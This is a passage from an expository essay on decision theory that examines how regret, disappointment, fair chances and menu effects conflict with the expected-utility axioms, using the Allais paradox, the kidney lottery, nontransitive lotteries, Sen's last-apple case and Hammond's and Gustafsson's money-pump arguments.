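# Judging a trajectory by what might have happened instead, and what this does to the axioms of preference

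## What it means to value a trajectory, and the axioms at stake

People often judge a course of events partly by what did not happen, such as a job they turned down or an accident they narrowly avoided. Decision theory, the study of how preferences and choices should fit together when results are uncertain, mostly leaves out such comparisons. In its standard form, the value of a course of events depends only on what it contains. People who also consider what might have happened can break the rules of consistency on which the theory rests.

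One driver overtakes a lorry on a blind bend, meets nobody and arrives five minutes early. A second driver stays behind the lorry. Overtaking there has a 0.9 probability of gaining 5 units of value and a 0.1 probability of a crash, which loses 100. Waiting is worth 0. The first driver comes out ahead if we count only what happened, but behind if we count the risk, because the expected value of overtaking was 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 100 = −5.5.

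Both numbers are right, because +5 is the value of one particular drive and −5.5 is the value of the gamble that produced it. Standard decision theory allows both, so a passenger doesn't contradict it by calling the overtaking stupid even though the drive ended safely. The problem arises if she lowers the value of the drive itself. Suppose she values the safe early arrival at only −5.5, since that was the value of the gamble. If she puts that figure back into the gamble, overtaking is worth 0.9 × (−5.5) − 0.1 × 100 = −14.95, so she has counted the crash twice. The value of the drive also depends on the traffic. On a quiet morning, with a 1 in 100 chance of a crash, the same early arrival would be worth 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 100 = 3.95.

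A more careful passenger could avoid the double counting by subtracting less, for the recklessness alone, but her valuation would still depend on a crash that never happened.

### Trajectories, lotteries, policies and prospects

A trajectory is the complete sequence of states and actions that occurred. An unrealised option is anything that could have occurred, by choice or by chance, but did not. For the first driver, waiting behind the lorry and crashing are both unrealised options.

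A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes or trajectories. Pulling out at the bend is a lottery over two trajectories. The driver chooses only the lottery, and which trajectory follows depends on the traffic.

A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does in every situation, including those it never reaches. The driver's policy covers whether to brake and drop back or press on if a van comes round the bend. On a day when no van comes, the trajectory doesn't show that part of the policy, yet the size of the risk depends on it. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, raises this difficulty for artificial agents that learn from rewards. To evaluate a trajectory that risked a visit to a difficult region but never entered it, one has to assume something about how the agent would have behaved there.

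Pitis therefore works with prospects. A prospect is a starting state together with the policy followed from it, before any chance events are resolved. (Other writers often use the word for any option.) The driver with a given set of habits who is about to pull out from behind the lorry faces a prospect, and the events the driver later recounts at dinner are a trajectory.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes preferring one option to another as considering it more desirable or more choice-worthy. Many economists have instead identified preference with choice behaviour. The first reading suits trajectories better, since people compare many trajectories they never had the chance to choose between.

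### The four axioms and the expected utility theorem

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the theorem that ties preferences over lotteries to numbers, starting from four conditions on those preferences. Below, A, B and C are lotteries, p is a probability, and a sure thing counts as a lottery with a single prize. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) is the source of the fruit examples and states the same axioms for distributions over an agent's whole history.

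1. Completeness: for any A and B, either A is at least as good as B or B is at least as good as A. Someone equally happy with an apple and a banana satisfies this; someone who cannot compare them does not.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Someone who ranks apples above bananas and bananas above chocolate has to rank apples above chocolate.
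3. Independence: A is at least as good as B exactly when a mixture of A with C is at least as good as a mixture of B with C in the same proportion, pA + (1 − p)C against pB + (1 − p)C. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to an equally weighted coin that pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails.
4. Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as good as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. For a banana ranked between the other two, there is a coin weight at which one would just as soon toss for the apple or the chocolate.

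These conditions do not all have the same standing. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. Suppose someone finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, but strictly prefers A to C. Starting with A, this person will swap it for B, swap B for C, and then give up C plus a small sum to get A back. Each trade fits the person's preferences, but after all three they have A again and less money.

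Completeness is easier to doubt, since it isn't obvious that a rational person must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. Continuity looks implausible when one of the outcomes is death, since hardly anyone would say that they would risk their life for $10, however small the risk. Yet the same people accept a small risk of death when they cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they have dropped.

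Independence matters most for what follows. Bowling and colleagues recall that people once found this axiom unlikely, which made them sceptical of von Neumann and Morgenstern's results. The argument for it is that the two coins differ only on heads. Both give chocolate on tails, so the chocolate should not affect which coin is preferred.

The theorem is that a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if each outcome can be given a number, its utility, such that the person always ranks lotteries by expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each weighted by its probability. The utilities are unique up to a positive affine transformation, so one may choose only the zero and the unit, as with temperature scales. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) formalises the result in the proof assistant Lean 4, and a computer has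 checked both the existence and the uniqueness of the utilities. Because the proof has no gap, anyone who dislikes the conclusion has to give up an axiom or change what counts as an outcome.

The driver's utilities can be derived from preferences between gambles. Once crashing is set at −100 and arriving early at 5, the utility of waiting depends on the odds at which a person would be indifferent between waiting and gambling on the other two outcomes. If those odds are 20 chances in 21 of arriving early and 1 in 21 of crashing, waiting has a utility of 20/21 × 5 − 1/21 × 100 = 0. That person would pull out only if the chance of arriving early were above about 95%. At this bend it is 90%, which gives pulling out an expected utility of −5.5, so the person waits. Doubling every utility and adding 1 would change the −5.5 to −10 and the 0 to 1, and the person would still wait.

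The theorem alone does not require the value of a trajectory to be the sum of its good and bad moments. Bowling and colleagues treat whole histories as outcomes, so utility can depend on the order of events, a promise broken halfway through, or anything else in the history. They need a fifth axiom to break the utility of a history into rewards collected step by step.

### One value per trajectory

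In the theorem, utility depends only on the outcome, so a trajectory has the same utility in every lottery that includes it, no matter which other trajectories could have occurred instead. The case of the two passengers calls this assumption into question.

The assumption has two parts, ethical actualism and separability. Ethical actualism holds that only what actually happens matters to value. The name comes from *Counterfactual Desirability* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2015). Separability requires us to compare two options by ignoring the states of the world in which they give the same result. It is the general idea behind independence and the sure-thing principle of the statistician Leonard Savage, whose version of the theory uses a person's own probabilities instead of given ones.

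In the road example, the first driver has arrived early and unhurt, so for an ethical actualist the crash that might have happened is irrelevant to how good the drive was. Separability concerns the plan made beforehand. Suppose a level crossing before the bend may be shut for the day, in which case the car turns back whether the driver meant to overtake or to wait. Under separability, the driver should ignore that possibility when choosing between the two plans. Their ranking should be the same whether turning back would mean a wasted afternoon or a pleasant one.

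Bradley and Stefánsson argue that neither idea implies the other and that expected utility requires both. Other writers on decision theory have often taken the second idea to follow from the first.

Whether the passenger's preferences violate the axioms also depends on how finely we describe outcomes. In her handbook chapter *Decision Theory*, Thoma reports that Savage wanted descriptions to cover everything that might happen to the person. She also cites a test from the philosopher James Joyce, by which a description is incomplete if someone would strictly prefer the outcome with some further circumstance to the same outcome without it. By that test, "arrives early" is incomplete for the passenger, who would rather arrive early without having risked a crash. If the description may include the escaped risk, "arrives early after a needless gamble" is a different outcome from "arrives early",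 and she can give it a lower utility without violating the axioms. Otherwise, her preferences conflict with the theory. Much of the philosophical dispute is about whether including the risk is legitimate and what drawbacks it has.

### Three comparisons with the unrealised

"What might have been" covers several comparisons, and they cause different kinds of damage.

Regret is the loss of value, felt or anticipated, from having passed up an option that would have turned out better. Bradley and Stefánsson's example is a person who picks an exciting but insecure job over a safe one, loses it, and finds unemployment all the worse because they could have had the safe job. The driver who waited can feel regret too, on seeing that the road beyond the bend was empty. The economist David Bell proposed a formula for regret in 1982, and *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*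 (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) restates it. The formula adds 1 − exp(−λ(y − y′)) to y, the result of the chosen option, where y′ is what the other option would have given and λ is a positive number that sets how strongly the comparison counts. Doing worse than the other option subtracts more value than doing better by the same margin adds. With λ at 0.1, the driver who waits and so misses a gain of 5 loses a further 0.65, while the driver who overtakes safely and so beats waiting by 5 gains only a further 0.39.

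A second comparison is with what would have happened had chance gone differently. Disappointment is the value lost when a chance event turns out worse than it might have, whatever one chose. Someone given a raffle ticket can be disappointed when it loses, even though they made no decision they could regret. The comparison can also raise the value of what happened. When two patients have an equal claim to one kidney, most people think it less bad that one goes without if a fair draw decided it, because the loser had a chance.

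The third comparison is with the other options on the menu, and it can matter even without uncertainty. A driver who can only wait or overtake may choose to wait. If overtaking at twice the speed is added to the menu, the same driver may choose ordinary overtaking because it now looks like a sensible middle course. This violates contraction consistency, the condition that an option chosen from a large menu is still chosen from any smaller menu that contains it. In a Stanford Encyclopedia example with three cars, speed stands out when comparing the first with the second, safety when comparing the second with the third, and beauty when comparing the first with the third. The resulting preferences may not be transitive. The philosopher John Broome replies that the desirability of a fully described option should not vary with what it is compared with.

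Disappointment can violate independence without violating transitivity. We can still give each lottery a single number, calculated from its own prizes and probabilities with a deduction for disappointment, and a ranking by single numbers cannot contain a cycle. But suppose two coins both give chocolate on tails, while one gives an apple on heads and the other a banana. If a much better prize replaces the chocolate, whoever gets heads has missed more. If that lowers the value of the apple more than that of the banana, the ranking of the two coins can flip although neither fruit has changed. Valuing a fair chance can violate independence in the same way, because the value of having had the chance depends on what the draw could have brought instead.

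Regret can also lead to violations of independence, and is a common explanation of the Allais paradox, a well-known pair of choices that conflicts with the axiom. It can make preferences intransitive too. The regret a person risks by choosing A depends on whether the alternative was B or C, so A no longer has a single value across comparisons. Regret therefore depends on the menu of available options, and Koch and colleagues treat regret theory as a special case of menu-dependent preference.

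Even asymmetry, the very weak condition that nobody strictly prefers A to B and also B to A, can fail. Pitis points out that it is unclear whether a comparison of two bare trajectories concerns what did happen or what could have happened. Someone who judges the two drives by arrival time on Monday and by risk on Tuesday will prefer one drive on Monday and the other on Tuesday.

Whether any of this violates the axioms depends on what the preferences range over. Koch and colleagues define them over the decision together with all potential outcomes, meaning the outcome that each available decision would produce, whether or not it is taken. They prove that on this larger domain, a person who maximises expected utility satisfies all four axioms, even if the utility includes regret. The same preferences can violate the axioms when projected onto realised outcomes alone.

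## How caring about what might have been breaks each axiom

Small examples are enough to produce these conflicts. In the examples below, an outcome includes only what someone ends up with, such as a sum of money or an apple, and not what they missed. The people in them may have good reasons for their preferences, but nobody can reproduce those preferences by giving each outcome one fixed value and maximising expected value.

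### A hundred tickets

Maurice Allais described his paradox in 1953. Bradley and Stefánsson use a simplified version, in which one of 100 tickets comes up at random. People choose first between L1 and L2, then between L3 and L4.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | £0 | £2500 | £2400 |
| L2 | £2400 | £2400 | £2400 |
| L3 | £0 | £2500 | £0 |
| L4 | £2400 | £2400 | £0 |

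Many people strictly prefer L2 to L1 and L3 to L4. L2 pays £2400 for certain, and they don't want to risk that for an extra £100 on 33 of the tickets. In the second choice they will probably win nothing anyway. The chance of a prize is 33 in 100 with L3 and 34 in 100 with L4, so they choose the bigger prize. Yet in both choices the riskier lottery's average payout is £9 higher (£2409 against £2400, then £825 against £816).

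Suppose these people maximise expected utility, with some utility u for each sum of money. Every ticket has a probability of 1/100, so we can multiply by 100 and simply count tickets. Preferring L2 to L1 then means that

u(£0) + 33u(£2500) + 66u(£2400) < 100u(£2400).

Preferring L3 to L4 means that 34u(£2400) + 66u(£0) < 67u(£0) + 33u(£2500). Taking 66u(£0) from both sides leaves

34u(£2400) < u(£0) + 33u(£2500).

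Now add 66u(£2400) to both sides:

100u(£2400) < u(£0) + 33u(£2500) + 66u(£2400).

This inequality reverses the one for L2 and L1, so no utilities can satisfy both, however little someone cares about the last £100.

These choices violate separability, under which people should ignore tickets 35–100, because in each choice those tickets pay the same whichever lottery they pick. Without that column of the table, L1 is identical to L3, and L2 to L4. The choices also violate independence. Let A be £2400 for certain and B a lottery that pays £2500 on 33 tickets out of 34 and nothing on the other. L2 gives a 34% chance of A and a 66% chance of £2400, and L1 is the same with B in place of A. L4 and L3 replace the 66% chance of £2400 with a 66% chance of nothing. Under independence, changing this shared part should not affect the ranking, but it reverses it.

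Koch and colleagues analyse a version from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, where the mixing is easier to see. Most subjects preferred $3000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4000, but also preferred a 20% chance of $4000 to a 25% chance of $3000. The second choice mixes each option in the first with a 75% chance of nothing, which cuts every chance of winning to a quarter of what it was.

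In the ticket version, the relevant unrealised option is the £2400 that the safer lottery would have paid. Bradley and Stefánsson attribute the preference to regret. Someone who picks L1 and wins nothing knows that they could have had £2400 for certain, whereas someone who picks L3 and wins nothing can tell themselves that they would probably have won nothing with L4 either, since 66 of the 67 tickets that lose in L3 also lose in L4.

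This explanation works only if people don't look at which ticket was drawn. Someone who picked L3 and sees ticket 1 come up knows that L4 would have paid £2400, the same as L2 would have paid on that ticket. In both choices, the riskier lottery pays £2400 less on ticket 1, £100 more on each of 33 tickets, and the same on the rest, so the possible regret is the same. Koch and colleagues get the Kahneman and Tversky pattern from Bell's regret formula, but they treat the two lotteries as independent draws.

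Disappointment produces the ticket pattern without any comparison between lotteries. Suppose winning nothing hurts more when a person had more to hope for, and the added loss equals half of the lottery's average payout. L2 always pays something, so it keeps its value of 2400. L1 drops from 2409 to about 2397, because the penalty of roughly 1205 applies to one ticket in 100. L3 is worth 825 − 0.67 × 412.5, or about 549, and L4 is worth 816 − 0.66 × 408, or about 547. The person therefore prefers L2 to L1 and L3 to L4.

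This person ranks the four lotteries in a single order, L2, L1, L3, L4, so their preferences are transitive. Their preferences are also complete and continuous, so independence is the only one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms that this person violates.

### One kidney and two patients

One can explain the ticket choices without mentioning what might have been. The philosopher Lara Buchak, for instance, attributes them to an aversion to risk. It is harder to leave out what might have been with a problem that goes back to Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*.

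In Bradley and Stefánsson's version, the two patients with an equal claim to a hospital's one kidney are Ann and Bob. Many people would rather toss a coin than simply give the kidney to Ann, and would also rather toss a coin than simply give it to Bob. Write ANN for the outcome in which Ann gets the kidney and BOB for the outcome in which Bob does. If these people maximise expected utility, then

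u(ANN) < ½u(ANN) + ½u(BOB),

u(BOB) < ½u(ANN) + ½u(BOB).

Adding the two lines gives u(ANN) + u(BOB) on each side, so the sum would have to be smaller than itself. The right-hand side of each line is the average of the two values, and an average cannot exceed both. If both outcomes are worth 10, the coin toss is worth 10. If giving the kidney to Ann is worth 10 and giving it to Bob is worth 8, the toss is worth 9, which is less than giving it to Ann.

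The conflict with independence doesn't depend on the patients' claims being equal. By completeness, either ANN is at least as good as BOB or BOB is at least as good as ANN. In the first case, independence implies that the ranking still holds when each outcome is mixed half and half with ANN. ANN mixed with itself is still ANN, and BOB mixed with ANN is the coin toss, so ANN is at least as good as the toss. In the second case, the same argument with the names swapped shows that BOB is at least as good as the toss. Either way, at least one of the outright gifts is at least as good as the toss.

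If the coin lands heads and Ann gets the kidney, the unrealised option is that it landed tails and Bob got the kidney. Whether or not the hospital tosses the coin, there is no better decision that it could regret not making.

Buchak's theory lets people give extra weight to risk, but Bradley and Stefánsson object that it rules out this preference, because in her theory too a lottery can never be worth more than its best prize.

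Transitivity again holds, since the toss ranks first and ANN and BOB tie for second. Contraction consistency holds as well, since a hospital that would toss the coin with all three options open would still toss it if one of the outright gifts were ruled out. Continuity can also hold. Suppose a coin that gives Ann the kidney with probability p has value 10 + 4p(1 − p). A fair coin is then worth 11, a coin weighted 9 to 1 in Ann's favour is worth 10.36, and an outright gift is worth 10. The bonus for fairness shrinks smoothly as the coin becomes more biased, so there is no jump in value that would violate continuity.

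### Three lotteries in a circle

Someone who compares each result with what the rejected option would have paid can violate transitivity as well.

Koch and colleagues give an example with three lotteries, each with three equally likely prizes:

- a pays 2, 4 or 9
- b pays 1, 6 or 8
- c pays 3, 5 or 7

Each lottery has an average prize of 5, so anyone who cares only about the average is indifferent between them. Another person might draw from both lotteries independently and care only whether the one they chose pays more, not by how much. Koch and colleagues call this kind of preference a counterfactual utility, a utility function that depends on both the realised outcome and what the other decisions would have produced. Here it is 1 if the chosen lottery pays more and 0 if it doesn't.

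For a against b there are nine equally likely cases, and the table shows which lottery pays more in each.

| | b pays 1 | b pays 6 | b pays 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a pays 2 | a | b | b |
| a pays 4 | a | b | b |
| a pays 9 | a | a | a |

Lottery a pays more than b in five of the nine equally likely cases, so this person prefers a to b. They also prefer b to c, because b pays more in five cases. Its 6 beats c's 3 and 5, and its 8 beats all three of c's prizes. Transitivity then requires them to prefer a to c. But they prefer c to a, because c's 3 beats a's 2, and its 5 and 7 each beat a's 2 and 4, which again makes five cases. These preferences form a cycle, so the person will pay for each swap around the money pump.

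The unrealised option here is the prize the rejected lottery would have given, and it changes from one comparison to the next. The cycle depends on a doing better against b than against c, and the whole difference comes from a's lowest prize, 2. That prize beats one of b's three prizes and none of c's, so drawing it is worth 1/3 to someone who turned down b and nothing to someone who turned down c.

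The result also depends on the coupling, an assumption about how the outcomes of different options are correlated. Each option's own probabilities don't determine this correlation. Suppose a single three-sided die decides all three lotteries, with each one's lowest prize on the first face, its middle prize on the second and its highest on the third. Then a beats b on two faces, b beats c on two and c beats a on two, which raises the probabilities in the cycle from 5/9 to 2/3. But if a's 2, 4 and 9 are on the same faces as b's 6, 8 and 1, b beats a on two faces and the preference between them reverses, although neither lottery has changed. Other cycles don't depend on the coupling. Koch and colleagues report one from Amit Sawant and Mats Stensrud, in which three medical treatments form a cycle however their results are correlated.

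Mathematicians have known about such cycles for decades. *On cyclic and nontransitive probabilities* (Vuksanovic and Hildebrand, 2020) gives a set of three-sided dice that seems to have first appeared in work by Moon and Moser, with the faces {1, 5, 9}, {2, 6, 7} and {3, 4, 8}. These dice are the columns of a magic square whose rows are a, b and c, and they also form a cycle with a probability of 5/9 at each step. Bradley Efron's four six-sided dice form a cycle with a higher probability, each beating the next with a probability of 2/3.

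There is a limit to how strong these cycles can get. For three independent lotteries without ties, each more likely than not to beat the next in the cycle, the smallest of the three probabilities plus the product of the other two cannot exceed 1. If all three equal p, then p + p² ≤ 1, so p is at most (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. For four lotteries the limit is Efron's 2/3, and it approaches 3/4 as the number of lotteries grows. Someone who preferred one lottery to another only when it had at least a 75% chance of paying more would never have cyclic preferences, as long as the draws were independent.

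Completeness and asymmetry still hold despite the cycle, because for any two lotteries one can work out which is more likely to pay more. Whether anything like independence holds again depends on the coupling. Suppose a and b are each mixed half and half with c. If one coin decides both mixtures, with one shared draw from c on tails, the mixtures always tie on tails and differ only on heads, where a is still more likely to beat b than to lose to it, so separability holds. If each mixture has its own coin and its own draws, the mixture containing a pays more with probability 16/36 and the one containing b with probability 17/36, so the person's preference reverses. This person can therefore respect separability while violating transitivity, which is the opposite of what happened with disappointment and the tickets.

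### The last apple

Anyone whose preferences form a cycle like this one also violates contraction consistency. Whichever lottery they choose from all three, they would choose one of the others over it if only those two were available. Koch and colleagues show this with the same lotteries, scoring each by how many of the others it beats on average. When all three are available, they tie with a score of one. A small bonus for a breaks the tie, so the person chooses a. If b and the bonus are removed, the person chooses c.

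Contraction consistency can also fail without any cycle or uncertainty. The standard example comes from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, and *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) sets it out in full. A guest at a dinner table can take the last apple in the fruit basket or take nothing. She would like the apple, but takes nothing out of decency. If there had been two apples in the basket, she would have taken one.

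When two apples are left, she can take the first, the second, or nothing, and she takes the first. Contraction consistency requires her to still take the first apple when the second is removed from the menu, but she takes nothing. She also violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, a standard condition in economics. Taking the apple when she could have taken nothing reveals that she finds it at least as good as taking nothing, but leaving it when it is the last one reveals that she prefers taking nothing.

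Adding a second apple changes her choice because she can take one and still leave one for someone else. She needn't like the second apple any better than the first. Her choices between pairs of options contain no cycle, because she prefers taking nothing to taking the only remaining apple, whichever apple it is, and is indifferent between two similar apples. Transitivity holds in that sense, but the pairwise ranking doesn't predict her choice from the full menu, where she takes an apple even though she preferred taking nothing to either apple in the pairs. Independence doesn't apply because there are no lotteries.

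Bossert and Suzumura show that we can recover an ordinary ranking by treating her manners as a separate rule. The rule forbids certain combinations of menu and option, and here it forbids only taking the last apple. Her choice must be at least as good as every permitted option, but it can be worse than a forbidden one. She can then always prefer an apple to nothing and still leave the last one in the basket, because the rule forbids taking it.

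This repair requires knowing the rule, because someone who saw only the two choices could not tell whether the guest was being polite or had changed her mind about apples. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concludes from such cases that nobody can judge whether any set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

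Another of Sen's examples looks similar, but here the extra option changes the choice by providing evidence. Someone accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea when the alternative is staying at home, but stays at home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. This also violates contraction consistency, since staying at home wins on the larger menu and loses on the smaller one. As Bossert and Suzumura explain, the guest may all along have ranked tea in a house without cocaine first, staying at home second, tea in a house with cocaine third and taking cocaine last. The guest only learns from the offer which kind of house it is. A guest who learned about the cocaine from a neighbour would also stay at home, even if the acquaintance offered only tea.

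## The view that unrealised options should not count

Many decision theorists side with the axioms in these conflicts. They think someone who prefers L2 to L1 and L3 to L4 has made a mistake and should, on reflection, change one of the two choices. Their oldest argument is about mutually exclusive events, and a later, more elaborate one is about people who make several choices in a row.

### Heads, tails and a car radio

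The economist Paul Samuelson gave the older argument in 1952. Suppose an apple is at least as good as a banana, and chocolate is at least as good as liquorice. Under Samuelson's axiom, a form of separability, a fair coin toss that gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails is at least as good as one that gives a banana on heads and liquorice on tails. His reason, as Bradley and Stefánsson quote it, is that either heads or tails must come up, and "if one comes up, the other cannot". He therefore saw no reason why the choice between the sweets should affect the choice between the fruits.

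The argument is persuasive because a person never receives a lottery's alternative prizes together. Whether milk is worth adding to a cup depends on whether the cup holds tea or lemonade, because the milk mixes with the drink. But a coin toss delivers either the heads prize or the tails prize, so chocolate on tails can't spoil an apple eaten on heads. John Broome asked how something that never happens could affect the value of something that does. He took Samuelson's remark to create a presumption in favour of separability, though he also looked for a way to allow for regret.

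Leonard Savage came to the same view after examining his own choices. He reported the preferences Allais expected, then noticed that they violated independence and decided he had been wrong. *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, by the economist Peter Hammond (2022), quotes Savage's comparison explaining how a preference can be an error. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to order it with a radio, for a total of $2,228.41, because the difference seems small. Then he reflects that if he already had the car, he would certainly not spend $93.85 on a radio for it.

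In the ticket lotteries, likewise, only the background changes between the two choices, from £2400 on the last 66 tickets to nothing. The man with the car already agrees that its price has no bearing on what a radio is worth to him, but someone who wants a sure £2400 thinks the background matters, because without it the money isn't sure. Savage's comparison therefore helps people who already suspect they have made a mistake, but gives others little reason to suspect it.

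Samuelson's argument is also incomplete, because it supports only ethical actualism, which doesn't by itself imply separability. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) describes a person who cares only about money and still makes Allais's choices. To her, ending up with nothing is equally bad whatever else she might have won, so she agrees with Samuelson that no prize contaminates another. She makes Allais's choices because she likes certainty, which is a feature of a whole lottery and not of any prize in it. An argument against her has to concern how she ranks lotteries, and Hammond tried to provide one.

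### Hammond's argument from decision trees

A decision tree is a branching diagram of a problem that unfolds over time. The person chooses the next branch at some branching points, or nodes, and chance determines it at others. Each path ends in a consequence. Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, asked how a person would have to behave across all such trees if she based her choices only on consequences.

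Hammond drew two requirements from this idea. First, only what can still happen matters at each node, so an agent should choose there as she would if the rest of the tree had never existed. Many writers call this requirement consequentialism, though Hammond used the word for the whole approach. Second, the shape of the tree should make no difference. If two trees offer her the same consequences with the same probabilities, her behaviour should lead to the same result in both. It shouldn't matter whether she settles on a plan at the start or decides as she goes along.

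Independence follows in a few steps. Suppose she prefers A to B, and take any third lottery C.

1. In one tree, chance moves first. With probability 1 − p she gets C, and with probability p she reaches a node where she chooses between A and B.
2. If she reaches that node, C can no longer happen. She therefore chooses as if A and B were the whole problem, and takes A.
3. Seen from the start, her behaviour in this tree gives her the mixture pA + (1 − p)C, although pB + (1 − p)C was also within her reach.
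4. In another tree, she chooses between those two mixtures at the outset and has no further choices. The same results are within reach, so she has to choose pA + (1 − p)C here too.

Her preference for A over B has therefore carried over to the mixtures, whatever C was.

The last step depends on dynamic consistency, the requirement that a person who reaches a node still prefers to do there what she preferred at the start. People can violate it even when nothing is uncertain. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, describes a procrastinator who values work and play separately and adds up the values, but discounts future play much more steeply than future work. Working every day is worth 3.00, and playing today and working from tomorrow is worth 3.20, so the procrastinator plays today. The same calculation gives the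 same answer tomorrow, and the person ends up playing every day, which is worth only 1.00. Pitis lists dynamic consistency as an axiom separate from independence, which he describes as the irrelevance of unrealised alternatives.

In a 2022 paper, Hammond restates the case in terms of regret. He calls a person's preferences "prerational" if some rule of behaviour, covering every finite decision tree, lets her avoid consequences she could have predicted she would regret. He proves that preferences are prerational if and only if they are complete and transitive and satisfy both independence and a strict form of Savage's sure-thing principle. By regret he means regret over a mistake, such as paying too much for a radio. He distinguishes this from regret over bad luck after a sensible gamble, and from the painful feeling in Bell's theory, which he would count as one of the consequences.

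### The switch and the charge

Allais's lotteries fit into a tree of this kind. The person gets nothing with probability 66/100. Otherwise she reaches a node where she chooses between £2400 for certain and a gamble that pays £2500 with probability 33/34 and nothing with probability 1/34.

| Plan | Seen from the start | Seen from the node |
|---|---|---|
| Take the money | 34% chance of £2400 (L4) | £2400 for certain |
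| Gamble | 33% chance of £2500 (L3) | 33/34 chance of £2500 |

At the start she prefers L3 to L4, so she plans to gamble. Suppose that at the node she prefers certainty, like the person in the earlier example, whose disappointment at winning nothing equals half of a lottery's average payout. At the start, the gamble is worth about 549 to her and the sure money about 547. At the node, the gamble's average payout is £2426, but a 1 in 34 chance of disappointment equal to half that amount lowers its value to about 2391, less than the £2400 on offer. She drops her plan and takes the money, although she has learned nothing she hadn't allowed for when planning.

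If she can foresee the switch, someone can charge her to prevent it. Before the draw, a stranger offers to remove the later choice for £1, so that she will gamble automatically if she gets that far. She knows that if she refuses, she would later take the £2400, so refusing is worth about 547 to her. Accepting is worth about 548, even after the £1 charge, so she accepts. But if she had refused and then gambled, she would have been £1 better off whichever ticket came up.

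This is, in essence, the Independence Money Pump of Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*. Unlike the victim of the simple money pump against intransitive preferences, she pays because she looks ahead. Gustafsson sets out what the argument needs:

- She uses backward induction, which means that she predicts her later choices and takes them into account now. She has to do so only at nodes she can reach without having already chosen irrationally.
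- When she strictly prefers one thing to another, some small payment leaves the preference intact.
- It is irrational to pay for something one could have kept for free, if one knew the whole problem in advance.
- If a set of preferences would lead an otherwise rational person to do this in some possible situation, the preferences are irrational, and the situation described is possible.
- Whether an option at a node is rational depends only on the parts of the tree that she can still reach from there. Gustafsson calls this decision-tree separability.

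The pump supports only a weak form of independence, on which someone who prefers A to B must not strictly prefer the mixture containing B to the mixture containing A. This is too weak for the expected utility theorem, because it allows a person to prefer A to B and be indifferent between the mixtures. To rule that out, Gustafsson also assumes completeness, transitivity and a dominance principle, by which a lottery gets worse if one of its possible prizes gets worse and nothing else changes. Gustafsson likewise argued in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* that defending different versions of the axiom requires different assumptions.

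We can't tell from Allais's four lotteries alone what someone would do at the node, and a person might escape this pump by preferring the gamble there. Gustafsson has another pump for her. Suppose a fair coin decides whether she holds L1 or L4. After the toss, she can pay £1 to exchange L1 for L2, or £1 to exchange L4 for L3. With Allais's preferences, she will pay either way if £1 is a small enough price. Yet before the toss, her chances are the same with or without the exchanges: 16.5% of £2500, 50% of £2400 and 33.5% of nothing. She can foresee paying £1 for nothing, so she will pay 50p at the outset to have the exchanges cancelled, though she could have kept her original position for free by refusing every offer.

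Some critics, including the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld, accept that she would pay but deny that this makes her irrational. On this view, a person who knows that she will take the £2400 at the node can't secure the free gamble by deciding on it now, so it isn't one of her options, and paying £1 is the best she can do. Gustafsson agrees that paying is sensible given her preferences, but he objects to the preferences themselves because they put the free gamble out of her reach.

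### Risks already borne

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, denies that she would switch. On his account, a risk that a person with such preferences has come through is gone "in the sense of having been consumed", as *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* quotes him, but it still matters to her choice. At the node she therefore still compares L3 with L4, including the 66% chance of nothing that she faced on the way. She still prefers L3, so she gambles as planned and has no reason to pay the stranger.

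Machina's example is a mother who has one item to give to one of her two children. Like the hospital with one kidney, she would rather toss a coin than simply favour either child. Suppose she tosses it and one child wins. If only what can still happen mattered, she would face the same choice as before, so she would toss again. The same would be true after every toss, and she would never give the item to either child. In fact she gives it to the winner, because the other child has had a fair chance.

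The mother's case is hard to dismiss. Gustafsson's simple pump doesn't work against her because it needs a strict preference between the two outright gifts, and she is indifferent between them. The longer version of the argument relies on the dominance principle, which people who care about fair chances also have a reason to doubt. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* gives the example of a coin toss that decides which of two friends gets some candy. The person tossing the coin can add extra candy for free, but only to the prize the friend on the left would win. They might decline because the two friends would no longer have a chance at equally good outcomes.

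It is less clear that the mother's case carries over to Allais's lotteries. The mother can say that the toss gave the losing child a chance, whereas the person at the node has only the fact that she might have won nothing a moment ago, which seems a strange reason to risk £2400 now.

The reply also suits some motives for Allais's choices better than others. Someone who dreads disappointment is worried about how she will feel later. If she gambles at the node and loses, she will have turned down a certain £2400, and it's hard to see why that would hurt less because she nearly didn't get the chance. This gives her a good reason to take the money, and she could have foreseen it at the start. Losing with L3 in a single draw, without seeing which ticket came up, would hurt less. If she pays £1 to have everything settled in one draw and never hear the details, she is paying to avoid some pain,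 so it isn't obvious that anyone has exploited her.

### Sticking to the plan

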